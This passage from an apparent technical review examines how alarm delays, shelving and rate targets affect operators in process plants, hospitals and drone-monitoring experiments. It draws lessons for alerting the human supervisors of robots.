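An off-delay follows the same formula, but *p* is now the chance that a sample falls on the safe side. During the clear fault that chance is 0.1, so an alarm with no off-delay clears after 10 seconds on average, even though the fault is still present. It sounds again after three more crossings. Over a ten-minute fault, the operator would hear roughly 44 alarms.

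If the alarm clears only after three safe samples in a row, the average time before it wrongly clears rises from 10 seconds to 18.5 minutes, and the same fault produces one or two alarms. The drawback is small, since after the fault has gone, the alarm takes about 3.3 seconds to clear instead of 1.1.

This also explains why Zang, Yang and Huang say delay timers can reduce missed alarms as well as false ones, though they also delay the response. If engineers count every second the alarm is off during a fault as a miss, an alarm that keeps switching off has a high missed-alarm rate, and an off-delay lowers it.

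#### Correlated noise

If an alarm requires ten crossings in a row, the formula predicts a wait of more than 300,000 years for a false alarm. This is too long for any real instrument because the formula assumes that each sample is independent of the one before. A bubble in a flow meter or a wave across a tank lasts for several seconds, so one crossing makes the next more likely.

Suppose 5 percent of samples still cross the limit in normal running, but after one crossing the next sample crosses with probability 0.8. Crossings then come in spells that last 5 seconds on average, and a new spell starts about every 100 seconds. An alarm that needs only one crossing sounds once per spell. An alarm that needs three in a row sounds in 64 percent of spells (0.8 × 0.8), or about every 156 seconds. The on-delay therefore makes false alarms only about one and a half times rarer, compared with 420 times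 rarer when the noise was independent.

To restore a gap of over two hours, this alarm would need 21 crossings in a row. Detection would then take about 81 seconds instead of 3.7, if samples during a clear fault still crossed independently 90 percent of the time. An on-delay has to last longer than the typical spell of noise. Sampling faster does not help, because ten readings of one bubble carry little more information than one. Engineers therefore need to check the plant's own records for how long excursions last as well as how often they happen.

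### Repeats, standing alarms and shelving

A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly within a short period, while a fleeting alarm does so only once. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems*, name chattering as one of four main causes of alarm overload. On-delays remove fleeting alarms. Off-delays and deadbands stop a single real excursion from raising repeated alarms.

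Plant alarms handle a lasting problem differently from SRI's assistants, which send a message and then suppress repeats for an interval. A new plant alarm flashes and sounds until the operator acknowledges it, then goes quiet but stays lit until the condition ends. The system doesn't need to estimate from elapsed time whether the operator still knows about the problem, because the operator has confirmed seeing the alarm and the light remains as a reminder.

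Alarm lights accumulate when the conditions that triggered them persist. An alarm whose condition persists is called a standing alarm, and after a long period, such as 24 hours, it becomes a stale alarm. According to Siemens, more than half of the standing alarms in many control rooms concern motors that are not running, often presumably because nobody needs them to run. A longer delay would only postpone these alarms. State-based alarming addresses the problem by changing or suppressing alarms according to what the equipment is supposed to be doing. For example, the system can withhold a low-flow alarm when the pump that drives the flow has already tripped.

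Operators can also silence an alarm by shelving it, which takes it off the alarm list for a limited time. This is useful when a faulty sensor may keep triggering its alarm all night before a technician can reach it. Siemens describes two safeguards: the alarm comes back when the time runs out, and the system displays all shelved alarms. Without a time limit, the next shift could inherit a silenced alarm and not know about it. Siemens's own software can also ask the operator to enter a reason for shelving.

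#### How much a repeat limit can remove

*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) measures the effect of suppressing repeat alarms, though on phones rather than in plants. The system listens for sounds of distress and alerts the user's friends, who check each alarm before it goes to the police. In about 182 hours of recordings from ten volunteers, it raised 2,180 false alarms. A 30-minute time-out on repeats cut the number reaching friends by 97 percent, to 64. Doubling the time-out to an hour removed only nine more.

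The reduction was so large because the false alarms came in bursts. One volunteer had 55 in 39 hours, and the half-hour rule reduced them to three. If those 55 had been scattered at random, the rule would have left around 30. A time-out provides most of its benefit once it is longer than a typical burst, and extending it further mainly adds risk. The figures cover only false alarms, so they do not measure how often the rule would have hidden a real emergency that followed a false alarm within half an hour.

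### How many alarms an operator can handle

The standards also set targets for the total number of alarms that reach one person. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a UK-based professional body for chemical engineers, combines the targets in ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
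| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Chattering and fleeting alarms | None | More than 5 |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

The EEMUA figures come from the 2013 edition of its guide, which has a separate benchmark of fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Many hazardous sites would struggle to meet that benchmark, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

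An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. By the usual definition, it starts when the rate passes ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds is a deadband. Without it, a plant with a rate hovering around ten would enter and leave a flood every few minutes, and one long episode would be counted as many floods.

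The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on an estimate of how long an operator needs to handle one. The IChemE Safety Centre assumes it takes about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement turn back. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering says operators can briefly handle ten alarms in ten minutes if the alarms are simple, such as a failed pump with a spare beside it, but not for many such periods in a row. It also reports that floods of hundreds of alarms per ten minutes, lasting for hours, are common. Another article in the magazine puts the highest manageable long-term rate at 12 alarms an hour and warns that more research on operators is needed to validate the published targets. ISA acknowledges on its blog that not everyone agrees with the numbers.

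Some plants exceed the targets by so much that the targets' exact values hardly matter. Human Factors 101 reproduces an account in which investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. The target would allow 72 alarms in a shift of that length.

False alarms alone can exceed these targets. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which evaluates attack detectors on a simulator and a real plant, converts false alarm rates into daily counts for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A detector that misfires on 0.1 percent of normal samples produces about three false alarms a day, and one that misfires on 1 percent produces about 29. One operator could handle either number. But if 100 such detectors misfired independently, the lower rate would produce about two false alarms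 every ten minutes, which is the most the targets allow even without any real problems. The higher rate would produce about 20, a permanent alarm flood.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For hours afterwards, the operators tried to steady the plant while flammable liquid flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The liquid eventually overwhelmed the pipework leading to the flare, which burns off excess gas, and escaped as a cloud that ignited, causing an explosion and fires.

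The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. If reading and acknowledging each alarm took five seconds, all 275 would have taken about 23 minutes. The two operators had 22 minutes between them, so they would have had no time to work out what was wrong. Siemens reports that the operators gave up on the alarm system as "being more of a hindrance than a help".

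Alarms were only part of the explanation. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, poor maintenance of plant and instruments, a modification whose possible consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control-room screens gave no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

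Delay timers would probably have done little in those 11 minutes, because they filter out brief excursions and a plant in serious trouble produces lasting ones. Siemens recommends that the control system detect a failing unit's state and hide all but the most significant alarms. At Milford Haven, though, the system showed the wrong position for a crucial valve. Suppression logic that relied on that reading could have hidden the alarms that contradicted it. Such logic needs independent evidence of the plant's state, such as a rising level in a vessel that is supposedly draining.

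A plant can also cut too many alarms. Siemens attributes the 2005 explosion at a Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, partly to the absence of level alarms that should have warned the operators. A plant could meet every alarm-rate target and still lack alarms it needs, because the targets measure only the alarms that sound.

### What carries over to robots

The formula also applies to any other monitor that repeatedly checks a condition, if its designers can estimate *p* from logs. But noise in robots will often be strongly correlated. A camera that takes 30 frames a second captures three in a tenth of a second, and a shadow that causes a false detection in one will be there in all three. A robot's designers should therefore measure how long false detections last before they decide how many consecutive detections to require.

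Off-delays and deadbands also work for autonomous agents with little change. When a robot climbs a ramp, its battery voltage sags and then recovers at the top, so a low-battery alert with a single limit could sound at every ramp. If the alert starts at 20 percent and clears at 25, the operator hears it once. State-based alarming transfers too, and SRI's separate allowances for turning and for lost GPS are an example.

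The length of a plant's on-delay does not transfer to autonomous agents, because that delay mainly filters noise and can end once there is enough evidence that the problem is real. It may be certain after three seconds that a robot is stuck, yet there may still be good reason to wait another 20 while it tries to back out. The formula gives the first period, but the second depends on how often the robot recovers and how much harm the wait does.

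Delays for software agents can be measured in events as well as in time. *Fire Now, Fire Later (2019)* applies an on-delay to software that predicts, after each event in a business process, whether the case will end badly. The software raises an alarm only if the predicted risk stays above a limit for a set number of consecutive events, and the designers tune the limit and the number together. Counting events suits an agent whose steps vary in length. But a frozen agent produces no more events, so the delay would never expire, and the monitor needs a clock as well.

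Alarm-rate targets for process plants need recalculating for robots, as the IChemE Safety Centre advises for industries without large central control rooms. Plants allow ten minutes for each alarm, which includes waiting for a physical process to respond, but freeing a robot might take two minutes. An operator who can spend half of each hour on alerts could then handle 15 an hour. If that operator supervises 20 robots, each could send one alert every 80 minutes on average.

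Alerts can far exceed that average when robots fail together. If a wireless access point goes down and 20 robots stop, the operator receives 20 alerts within seconds, twice the number that defines an alarm flood in a process plant. A power cut in San Francisco caused a similar surge of requests from Waymo's robotaxis. Longer delays would just postpone all the alerts. Grouping them under one message about the network would help more, as long as the operator can still see whether any of the 20 robots has stopped somewhere dangerous.

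Shelving needs an extra rule for machines that move. An operator might shelve repeated obstacle alerts for an hour while a robot works beside a busy packing station. If the robot finishes after ten minutes and drives to a loading dock, its obstacle alerts will stay silenced for another 50 minutes, even though the reason for shelving them no longer applies. Shelving should therefore end when the robot changes its task or location, or when the time runs out, whichever comes first.

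## Hospital monitors: what delays and repeated alarms do to staff

Much like a plant alarm, a bedside monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, and a nurse decides whether to go and look. A ward nurse usually has several patients and is often out of the room when an alarm starts, much as an operator with several robots would be. Researchers have timed nurses' responses and calculated how many alarms a short delay would remove.

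### How many alarms a short delay removes

*Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) reprints a 2009 study by Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow. An observer spent 200 hours over 24 days in a 12-bed intensive care unit, watching the room of one patient on a ventilator each day and logging every alarm and everyone who came in.

The observer logged 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. Görges and his co-authors called an alarm effective if a qualified member of staff acted on it within five minutes of its end, and ineffective if nobody qualified was there or came. They called it ignored if someone qualified was in the room but did nothing, or if it was silenced from the nursing station. They classed 23 percent of alarms as effective, 36 percent as ineffective and 41 percent as ignored. Only 5 percent of all alarms led staff to do something for the patient.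 The other effective alarms led to technical fixes, such as restarting a pump.

Half of the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. A 14-second delay would have removed 51 percent of the 934 ignored and ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay 67 percent. Nurses set off 152 ignored or ineffective ventilator alarms while washing or repositioning patients, cleaning their mouths or clearing their airways. Görges and his co-authors estimate that a 19-second delay, plus sensors that detect this kind of care, would cut the 934 alarms to 274. The delay alone would leave about 307, so the sensors would remove only about 33 more, presumably because most of the alarms nurses set off during care were short too.

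These figures are calculated from a log, using definitions that favour the delay. An alarm that stops after ten seconds will often count as ineffective whatever caused it, because nobody has time to arrive. The definitions are also based on what staff did, not what the patient needed, so an alarm that a nurse wrongly ignored counts the same as a worthless one.

The 14-second delay would also have withheld some useful alarms. About 548 alarms lasted less than 15 seconds, including 479 ignored and ineffective ones that the delay would have withheld. So at most 69 of the roughly 280 effective alarms were that short.

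A delay doesn't prevent alarms that never clear by themselves. Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein, kept sounding until someone attended to them, and 83 percent of their alarms led to a technical fix.

### Waiting longer or lowering the limit

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, as a percentage of the most it could carry, and is often set to sound an alarm at 90 percent. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1998), in *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms*, replayed the recordings of 200 patients who had just had surgery. At a limit of 90 percent there were 1,535 alarms, 705 of them false. A delay of 6 seconds would have removed almost half of all the alarms, and a delay of 18 seconds would have removed about 82 percent.

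An 82 percent cut removes about 1,260 alarms. Only 705 were false, so at least 550 of the 830 true alarms would also have been removed. In those cases the patient's oxygen really was low, but it recovered within 18 seconds. The replay cannot show whether those alarms were unwanted, because that is a medical judgement. Each remaining alarm would have come 18 seconds later.

Lowering the limit from 90 to 85 percent removed the same share of alarms in that replay, but a randomised trial shows why a lower limit can be dangerous. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997), in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, assigned 647 recovery room patients to one limit or the other.

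| Outcome | Limit of 90% (320 patients) | Limit of 85% (327 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,007 | 395 |
| Patients at or below 90% oxygen for over a minute | 11% | 20% |
| Patients at or below 85% oxygen for over a minute | 2% | 6% |

The lower limit cut alarms by about 60 percent, but nearly doubled the share of patients with a lasting spell of low oxygen and tripled the share with a severe one. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman calculated that keeping the limit at 90 percent and adding a 15-second delay would have removed as many alarms. They did not test the delay on patients, so the trial does not show whether it is safe.

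The delay is still likely to be safer than the lower limit, because a patient whose oxygen falls to 87 percent and stays there sets off the delayed alarm after 15 seconds but never sets off the alarm with the lower limit. SRI's 150-metre position threshold has the same weakness as the lower limit.

Lowering the limit for low-oxygen alarms removes many of them. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* simulated alarm settings on 94,575 hours of monitoring from 3,430 patients. The table shows some of the predicted numbers of low-oxygen alarms per patient per day.

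| Delay | Limit of 89% | Limit of 85% | Limit of 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 28.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 22.8 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 40 seconds | 17.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

Doubling the delay at a limit of 89 percent removes 39 percent of the alarms, while lowering the limit by four points at a delay of 20 seconds removes 83 percent. But lowering the limit also let more patients run short of oxygen in the trial, so alarm counts alone are a poor basis for choosing settings.

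Some monitors instead average the readings over a longer period, which smooths out brief dips. In 1998, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman suggested averaging over about 40 seconds to suppress false alarms. Later, *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* estimated from the records of ten premature babies that averaging over 16 seconds instead of 2 would cut alarms by 53 percent but make each one 2.15 times as long. The total time in alarm would hardly change, because several short dips would merge into one long, shallow one, and staff would see fewer and milder events than had occurred. A 15-second delay with 2-second averaging cut alarms by 67 percent without distorting the readings.

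Welch (2011), in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms and Alarm Fatigue*, also advises against averaging readings over more than 16 seconds. Welch worked for Masimo, which makes pulse oximeters, and used 32 million readings from its equipment in ten hospitals. A 15-second delay cut alarms by 70 percent, and combining it with an oxygen saturation limit of 88 percent cut them by more than 85 percent. Welch says these settings preserve the alarms that need action, but admits that the data did not record which alarms needed it.

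### Why nurses respond slowly

A nurse might take 15 minutes to answer a child's eightieth alarm of the afternoon for several reasons. The nurse may be desensitised, and barely notice such a familiar sound. The nurse may be overloaded, with too much to do or too many alarms to sort through. Or the nurse may have reasonably judged that this child's monitor goes off whenever he kicks.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A new sound might help a desensitised nurse, and fewer patients might help an overloaded one, but neither would change the mind of a nurse who has good reason to think the alarm is worthless. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know how nurses respond to alarms that matter. Desensitised nurses should be slow to respond to those alarms too, while nurses who are judging alarms well should still respond quickly.

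#### The 2015 study: more alarms, slower responses

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours at a children's hospital. Half of the patients were in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers judged from the video whether each alarm needed action. Among alarms about the patient's condition, 12.9 percent needed action in intensive care and 1 percent on the ward.

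The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door after each of 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared each response time with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, time to answer 75% of alarms |
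|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

Modelled response times in the top group were two to three times those in the bottom group. On the ward, the average rose because nurses took close to an hour to answer some alarms. The median response time was slightly shorter in the top group, at 8.3 minutes compared with 9.8 minutes in the bottom group. The top groups were small, with 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care, and the difference between them and the middle groups could be due to chance.

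This pattern fits all three explanations. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for the nurse's workload or the patient's condition. A nurse may respond slowly because the patient next door needs urgent care, or because the nurse has already checked several times on a child who has set off 80 alarms in two hours.

#### The 2017 study: the effect disappears

In *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (2017), MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues describe the 2015 study as a pilot for a larger one by the same team. The larger study covered 38 nurses and 100 children on one unit over 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or about one in 235, needed action.

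This time the researchers could adjust for other influences. The number of recent alarms that had needed no action no longer affected response time, but several other factors did. The adjusted median was 10.4 minutes for most alarms and 1.2 minutes for alarms that reported a lethal heart rhythm. Nurses took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 minutes if not. They took 11.7 minutes when family was in the room and 6.3 minutes when the child was alone. Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two patients took 10.6 minutes.

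Most of these differences seem to reflect nurses' judgement. A parent at the bedside can call for help, and a child who needed help earlier is more likely to need it again. The difference between nurses with one patient and those with several suggests overload, though hospitals also tend to give the sickest patients their own nurse. Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced nurses in 8.8, possibly because experienced nurses had become desensitised to alarms or had learned which ones to leave.

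*How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses took less than a minute on average to respond to alarms that needed action. The hospital concludes that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. That is hard to reconcile with general desensitisation, but it rests on at most 50 alarms. The definition of an alarm that needed action may also exaggerate the nurses' skill. A nurse who arrives within a minute may find a problem to treat, but after ten minutes the problem may have passed, and reviewers may then decide that the alarm needed no action.

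The study does not rule out fatigue that builds up over longer periods. Nurses responded a little more slowly with every hour of their shift, and the study counted alarms over only two hours, which is short for someone who has heard them for years.

Nurses on that unit could not answer every alarm. Each patient's monitor produced about 21 alarms an hour, so a nurse with three such patients would face 64 an hour. Spending one minute checking each alarm would leave no time for other work.

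Delaying an alarm by 15 seconds adds about 2 percent to a typical response time of 10.4 minutes, but about 20 percent to the 1.2-minute response time for a lethal heart rhythm. A delay that suits low-oxygen alarms can therefore be far too long when a patient's heart has stopped.

### Repeated reminders in clinical software

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether overload or desensitisation better explains alert fatigue. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over that period, software showed these clinicians 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

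Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient in the same year. These drops are relative, so a clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders would be expected to accept 14 percent with one more per visit and about 10 percent with two more. The number of patient visits per year made no difference to acceptance.

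Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were growing used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only a flu vaccine reminder followed that pattern, and patients seen late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere.

Six new reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may already have been used to them. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

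Overload is harder to separate from good judgement in this study. A repeated reminder usually gives the clinician no new information, so declining it may be right, and nobody reviewed whether the refusals were appropriate. The figures also compare clinicians with one another, so they do not show that any one clinician's acceptance fell as reminders increased.

Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time still accepted about 12 percent of the repeats, compared with 0.1 percent for drug warnings. Repeating a dismissed reminder can therefore sometimes be worthwhile.

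Ancker and colleagues mention another possibility, called probability matching, in which the share of alarms people respond to roughly matches the share that turn out to merit a response. This can be a poor strategy. Suppose one alarm in ten is real and nothing distinguishes it from the rest. Someone who answers one in ten at random will miss 90 percent of the real ones. They should instead answer every alarm or none, depending on how serious a real one is. Matching does little damage only when people can tell which alarms are likely to be real, as the nurses in Philadelphia apparently could.

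### Recent attempts to reduce the burden

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns and confirms that most alarms are brief, with 87 percent lasting 30 seconds or less. It provides little evidence on whether removing them is safe. The study treats such short alarms as unwarranted, but brevity is weak evidence of that, since the work on premature babies includes a warning against hiding the number of short dips.

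*Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026) applied stricter limits and minimum durations to signals from patients who had left hospital. The median number of alerts per patient per day fell from 74 to 5. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the remaining alerts would still have caught patients who were getting worse.

Software can also learn which alerts to suppress from each clinician's past responses. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that this was feasible in single-site studies, which falls well short of showing that patients benefit. A system trained on a clinician's dismissals will also learn from the mistaken ones, and will then hide alerts that might have corrected those mistakes.

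Wearable monitors have often made matters worse for staff. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff worn out by earlier experience turned alarms off or avoided them.

Cutting the number of alarms does not reliably relieve staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* reports a 2016 pilot in an intensive care unit, where alarms fell from 64,500 to 49,319 after the unit changed its default settings and trained staff. The researchers concluded that the changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Nurses still heard about three-quarters as many alarms as before, so they may have had little reason to trust them more. Only 24 nurses completed the surveys both before and after the changes, so the pilot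 could have missed a modest improvement.

Nurses can also respond faster without any change to the alarms. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses who received a reminder of good alarm practice responded 15 to 23 percent faster, while a comparison group did not improve. Some of their earlier slowness was therefore probably habit.

Surveys of fatigue may miss staff who have stopped relying on a system's alerts. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said of poor alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". That clinician feels no strain but would be just as likely as a fatigued colleague to miss an important alert.

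### What carries over to robots

A patient's blood oxygen keeps falling during an alarm delay, so hospital studies consider delays of seconds. A robot that has stopped in an empty aisle loses only working time, so its monitor can reasonably wait a minute or more while the robot tries to free itself. This doesn't apply to a drone in flight or a robot on a level crossing. The delay threshold should therefore depend on whether the robot is somewhere it can safely stay. If it can't reach such a place, it should alert the operator almost immediately.

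The effect of a delay depends as much on what the robot does after it stops. If it keeps trying to free itself, many problems will clear without help, as brief dips in a patient's oxygen level do, and a delay will prevent those alerts. If its software makes it wait for a person, the problem will last until someone comes, as with an infusion pump. Every alert it sends is then worth answering eventually, and a delay only postpones help.

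The recovery-room trial gives engineers a reason to be careful about how they reduce alerts. For example, a delivery robot might alert its operator when it falls below half its planned speed. Requiring the slowdown to last 30 seconds would delay each alert by at most 30 seconds, provided the robot stays slow. Lowering the limit to a quarter of planned speed might remove as many alerts, but a robot with a failing motor that kept moving at 30 percent of planned speed would never trigger one.

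Robot engineers can also avoid a weakness in the hospital data by recording whether each event needed help, separately from whether the operator responded. One way is to let robots in safe places keep trying for a few minutes without an alert and log how many recover. Hospitals could not run this test because it would mean withholding patient alarms from staff.

The nurses' apparent skill at picking out important alarms may not carry over to remote operators. The nurses knew the children, could hear what kind of alarm it was and knew whether a parent was in the room. An operator who sees only "robot 14 needs help" lacks this kind of information, and after 200 such messages may be able to judge the next one only by how often the earlier ones mattered. Alerts should therefore include comparable context: what the robot was doing, whether it is safe where it is, what it has tried, and whether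 its last few alerts needed anyone to act.

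## Drone-control experiments: false alarms against missed alarms

The nurses in those studies had to decide what to do when an alarm sounded. An operator also has to decide what to do when no alert is sounding, which is most of the time. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action as long as no alert comes. A warehouse operator who opens the camera feed as soon as a "stuck" alert arrives is complying, while one who plans tomorrow's routes without glancing at the robots, because no alert has come, is relying on the alerts.

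In theory, each kind of error changes only one part of an operator's behavior. False alarms lead operators to check an alert before acting on it, and missed events lead them to watch the robots even when no alert has come. If people behaved this way, a more sensitive detector would slow their responses to alerts because it raises more false alarms, and a less sensitive one would take their attention away from other work because it misses more events. Researchers at the University of Illinois tested this with simulated drones.

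### Flying a drone with an imperfect alert

In an experiment that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, pilots steered a simulated drone through a series of waypoints, searched the ground for targets, and watched four gauges for system failures. An alarm sounded when the software registered a failure, whether or not one had occurred. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that more misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance. The measures of the pilots' other tasks were not sensitive enough to settle whether false alarms affected both.

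Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking while that article was still in press, and reported the results in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). Thirty-nine student pilots each flew nine scored legs. On each leg, they flew to a target such as a building, circled it, and used a camera to answer a question such as which weapons stood on its south side. They also looked for small camouflaged targets on the way. Ten system failures occurred during the flights, each lasting 30 seconds.

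One group of pilots had no alerts, and another had perfect ones. The other two groups had alerts that the researchers called 60 percent reliable, because they made four errors for every ten failures. In one group, those errors were three false alarms and one missed failure, and in the other, one false alarm and three missed failures. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect, but not how often.

| Measure | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
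|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy with a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time to those failures | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet flight | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found in quiet flight | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

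Pilots in the miss group looked at the gauges within four seconds of an alert, as quickly as pilots with perfect alerts, so their compliance had not dropped. But when there was no alert, they spent more than three times as much of their time looking at the gauges as pilots with perfect alerts did. They also found fewer camouflaged targets, though that difference could be due to chance.

The false-alarm group took 16 seconds to look, and Wickens and colleagues estimate that they then spent about another seven checking the readings before they responded. Their aid announced nine failures out of ten, yet while busy they detected less than half as many as pilots who had no alerts at all. (The two timing rows probably cover different sets of failures, because the pilots without alerts appear to have responded before they looked.)

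The same unreliable aid that hurt pilots under high workload helped those who had time to check it. When workload was low, every group detected every failure, and pilots with any of the three aids responded in about two to three and a half seconds, compared with seven seconds for pilots without one.

Each group had only about ten pilots, and those in the false-alarm group heard just three false alarms each. Some of their caution may have come from the researchers' warning about the aid rather than from experience with it.

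### Do false alarms also weaken reliance?

The false-alarm group looked at the gauges twice as much in quiet flight as the group with perfect alerts, though it had little reason to if silence was nearly always trustworthy. Dixon and colleagues published a more sensitive test of this in a 2007 journal article.

Thirty-two students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target, and they read a deliberately awkward gauge to work out whether its value had left a permitted range, pressing a key if it had. The students did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds each, half of them with a fault. A fourth group worked without an aid.

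| | Perfect aid | False-alarm aid | Miss aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults announced, out of 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silent trials with no fault | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Average time to report a fault | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, but one erred only by giving false alarms and the other only by missing faults. Students in the false-alarm group could trust silence completely, so until an alert came they should have ignored the gauge and held the ball as steadily as those with the perfect aid. Instead, their average tracking error before any alert or fault was 243, compared with 98 for the group with a perfect aid and 131 for the group with none. The miss group's error was 182, and the difference between it and the false-alarm group's could be due to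 chance.

The false-alarm group also took more than twice as long to report faults as students with no aid, who averaged 0.82 seconds. Students in the false-alarm group doubted the alerts but still reported a fault after 35 percent of false alarms. The published agreement rates imply that each of them gave about 15 wrong answers in 80 trials, compared with about nine in the miss group and four with the perfect aid.

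Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both responses and do more harm overall than misses. They offer three possible reasons for the damage to reliance. The extra sounds may have distracted the students. People may notice false alarms more than misses, and so come to distrust the whole system. Or the students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alert faster.

The experiment's design gave students a good reason to look early. The false-alarm aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so silence at the start of a trial meant an alert was probably seconds away. A warehouse robot's alerts are much less predictable, so reliance might suffer less there.

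#### The 2026 experiments

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested the idea that people simply notice false alarms more than misses. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose misses the researchers had made as noticeable as its false alarms. Participants lost about as much trust in an aid prone to false alarms as in one prone to misses, but they still complied less with the first and relied less on the second.

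The experiment therefore supports the original distinction between the two responses. The equal loss of trust suggests that false alarms did more damage than missed alarms in earlier studies partly because people noticed them more.

Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, adds that trust accounted statistically for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. A survey of operators' trust might therefore not show that they had started checking the robots by hand. The imperfect aids in this experiment were right 70 percent of the time, an error rate Yamani calls unrealistically high.

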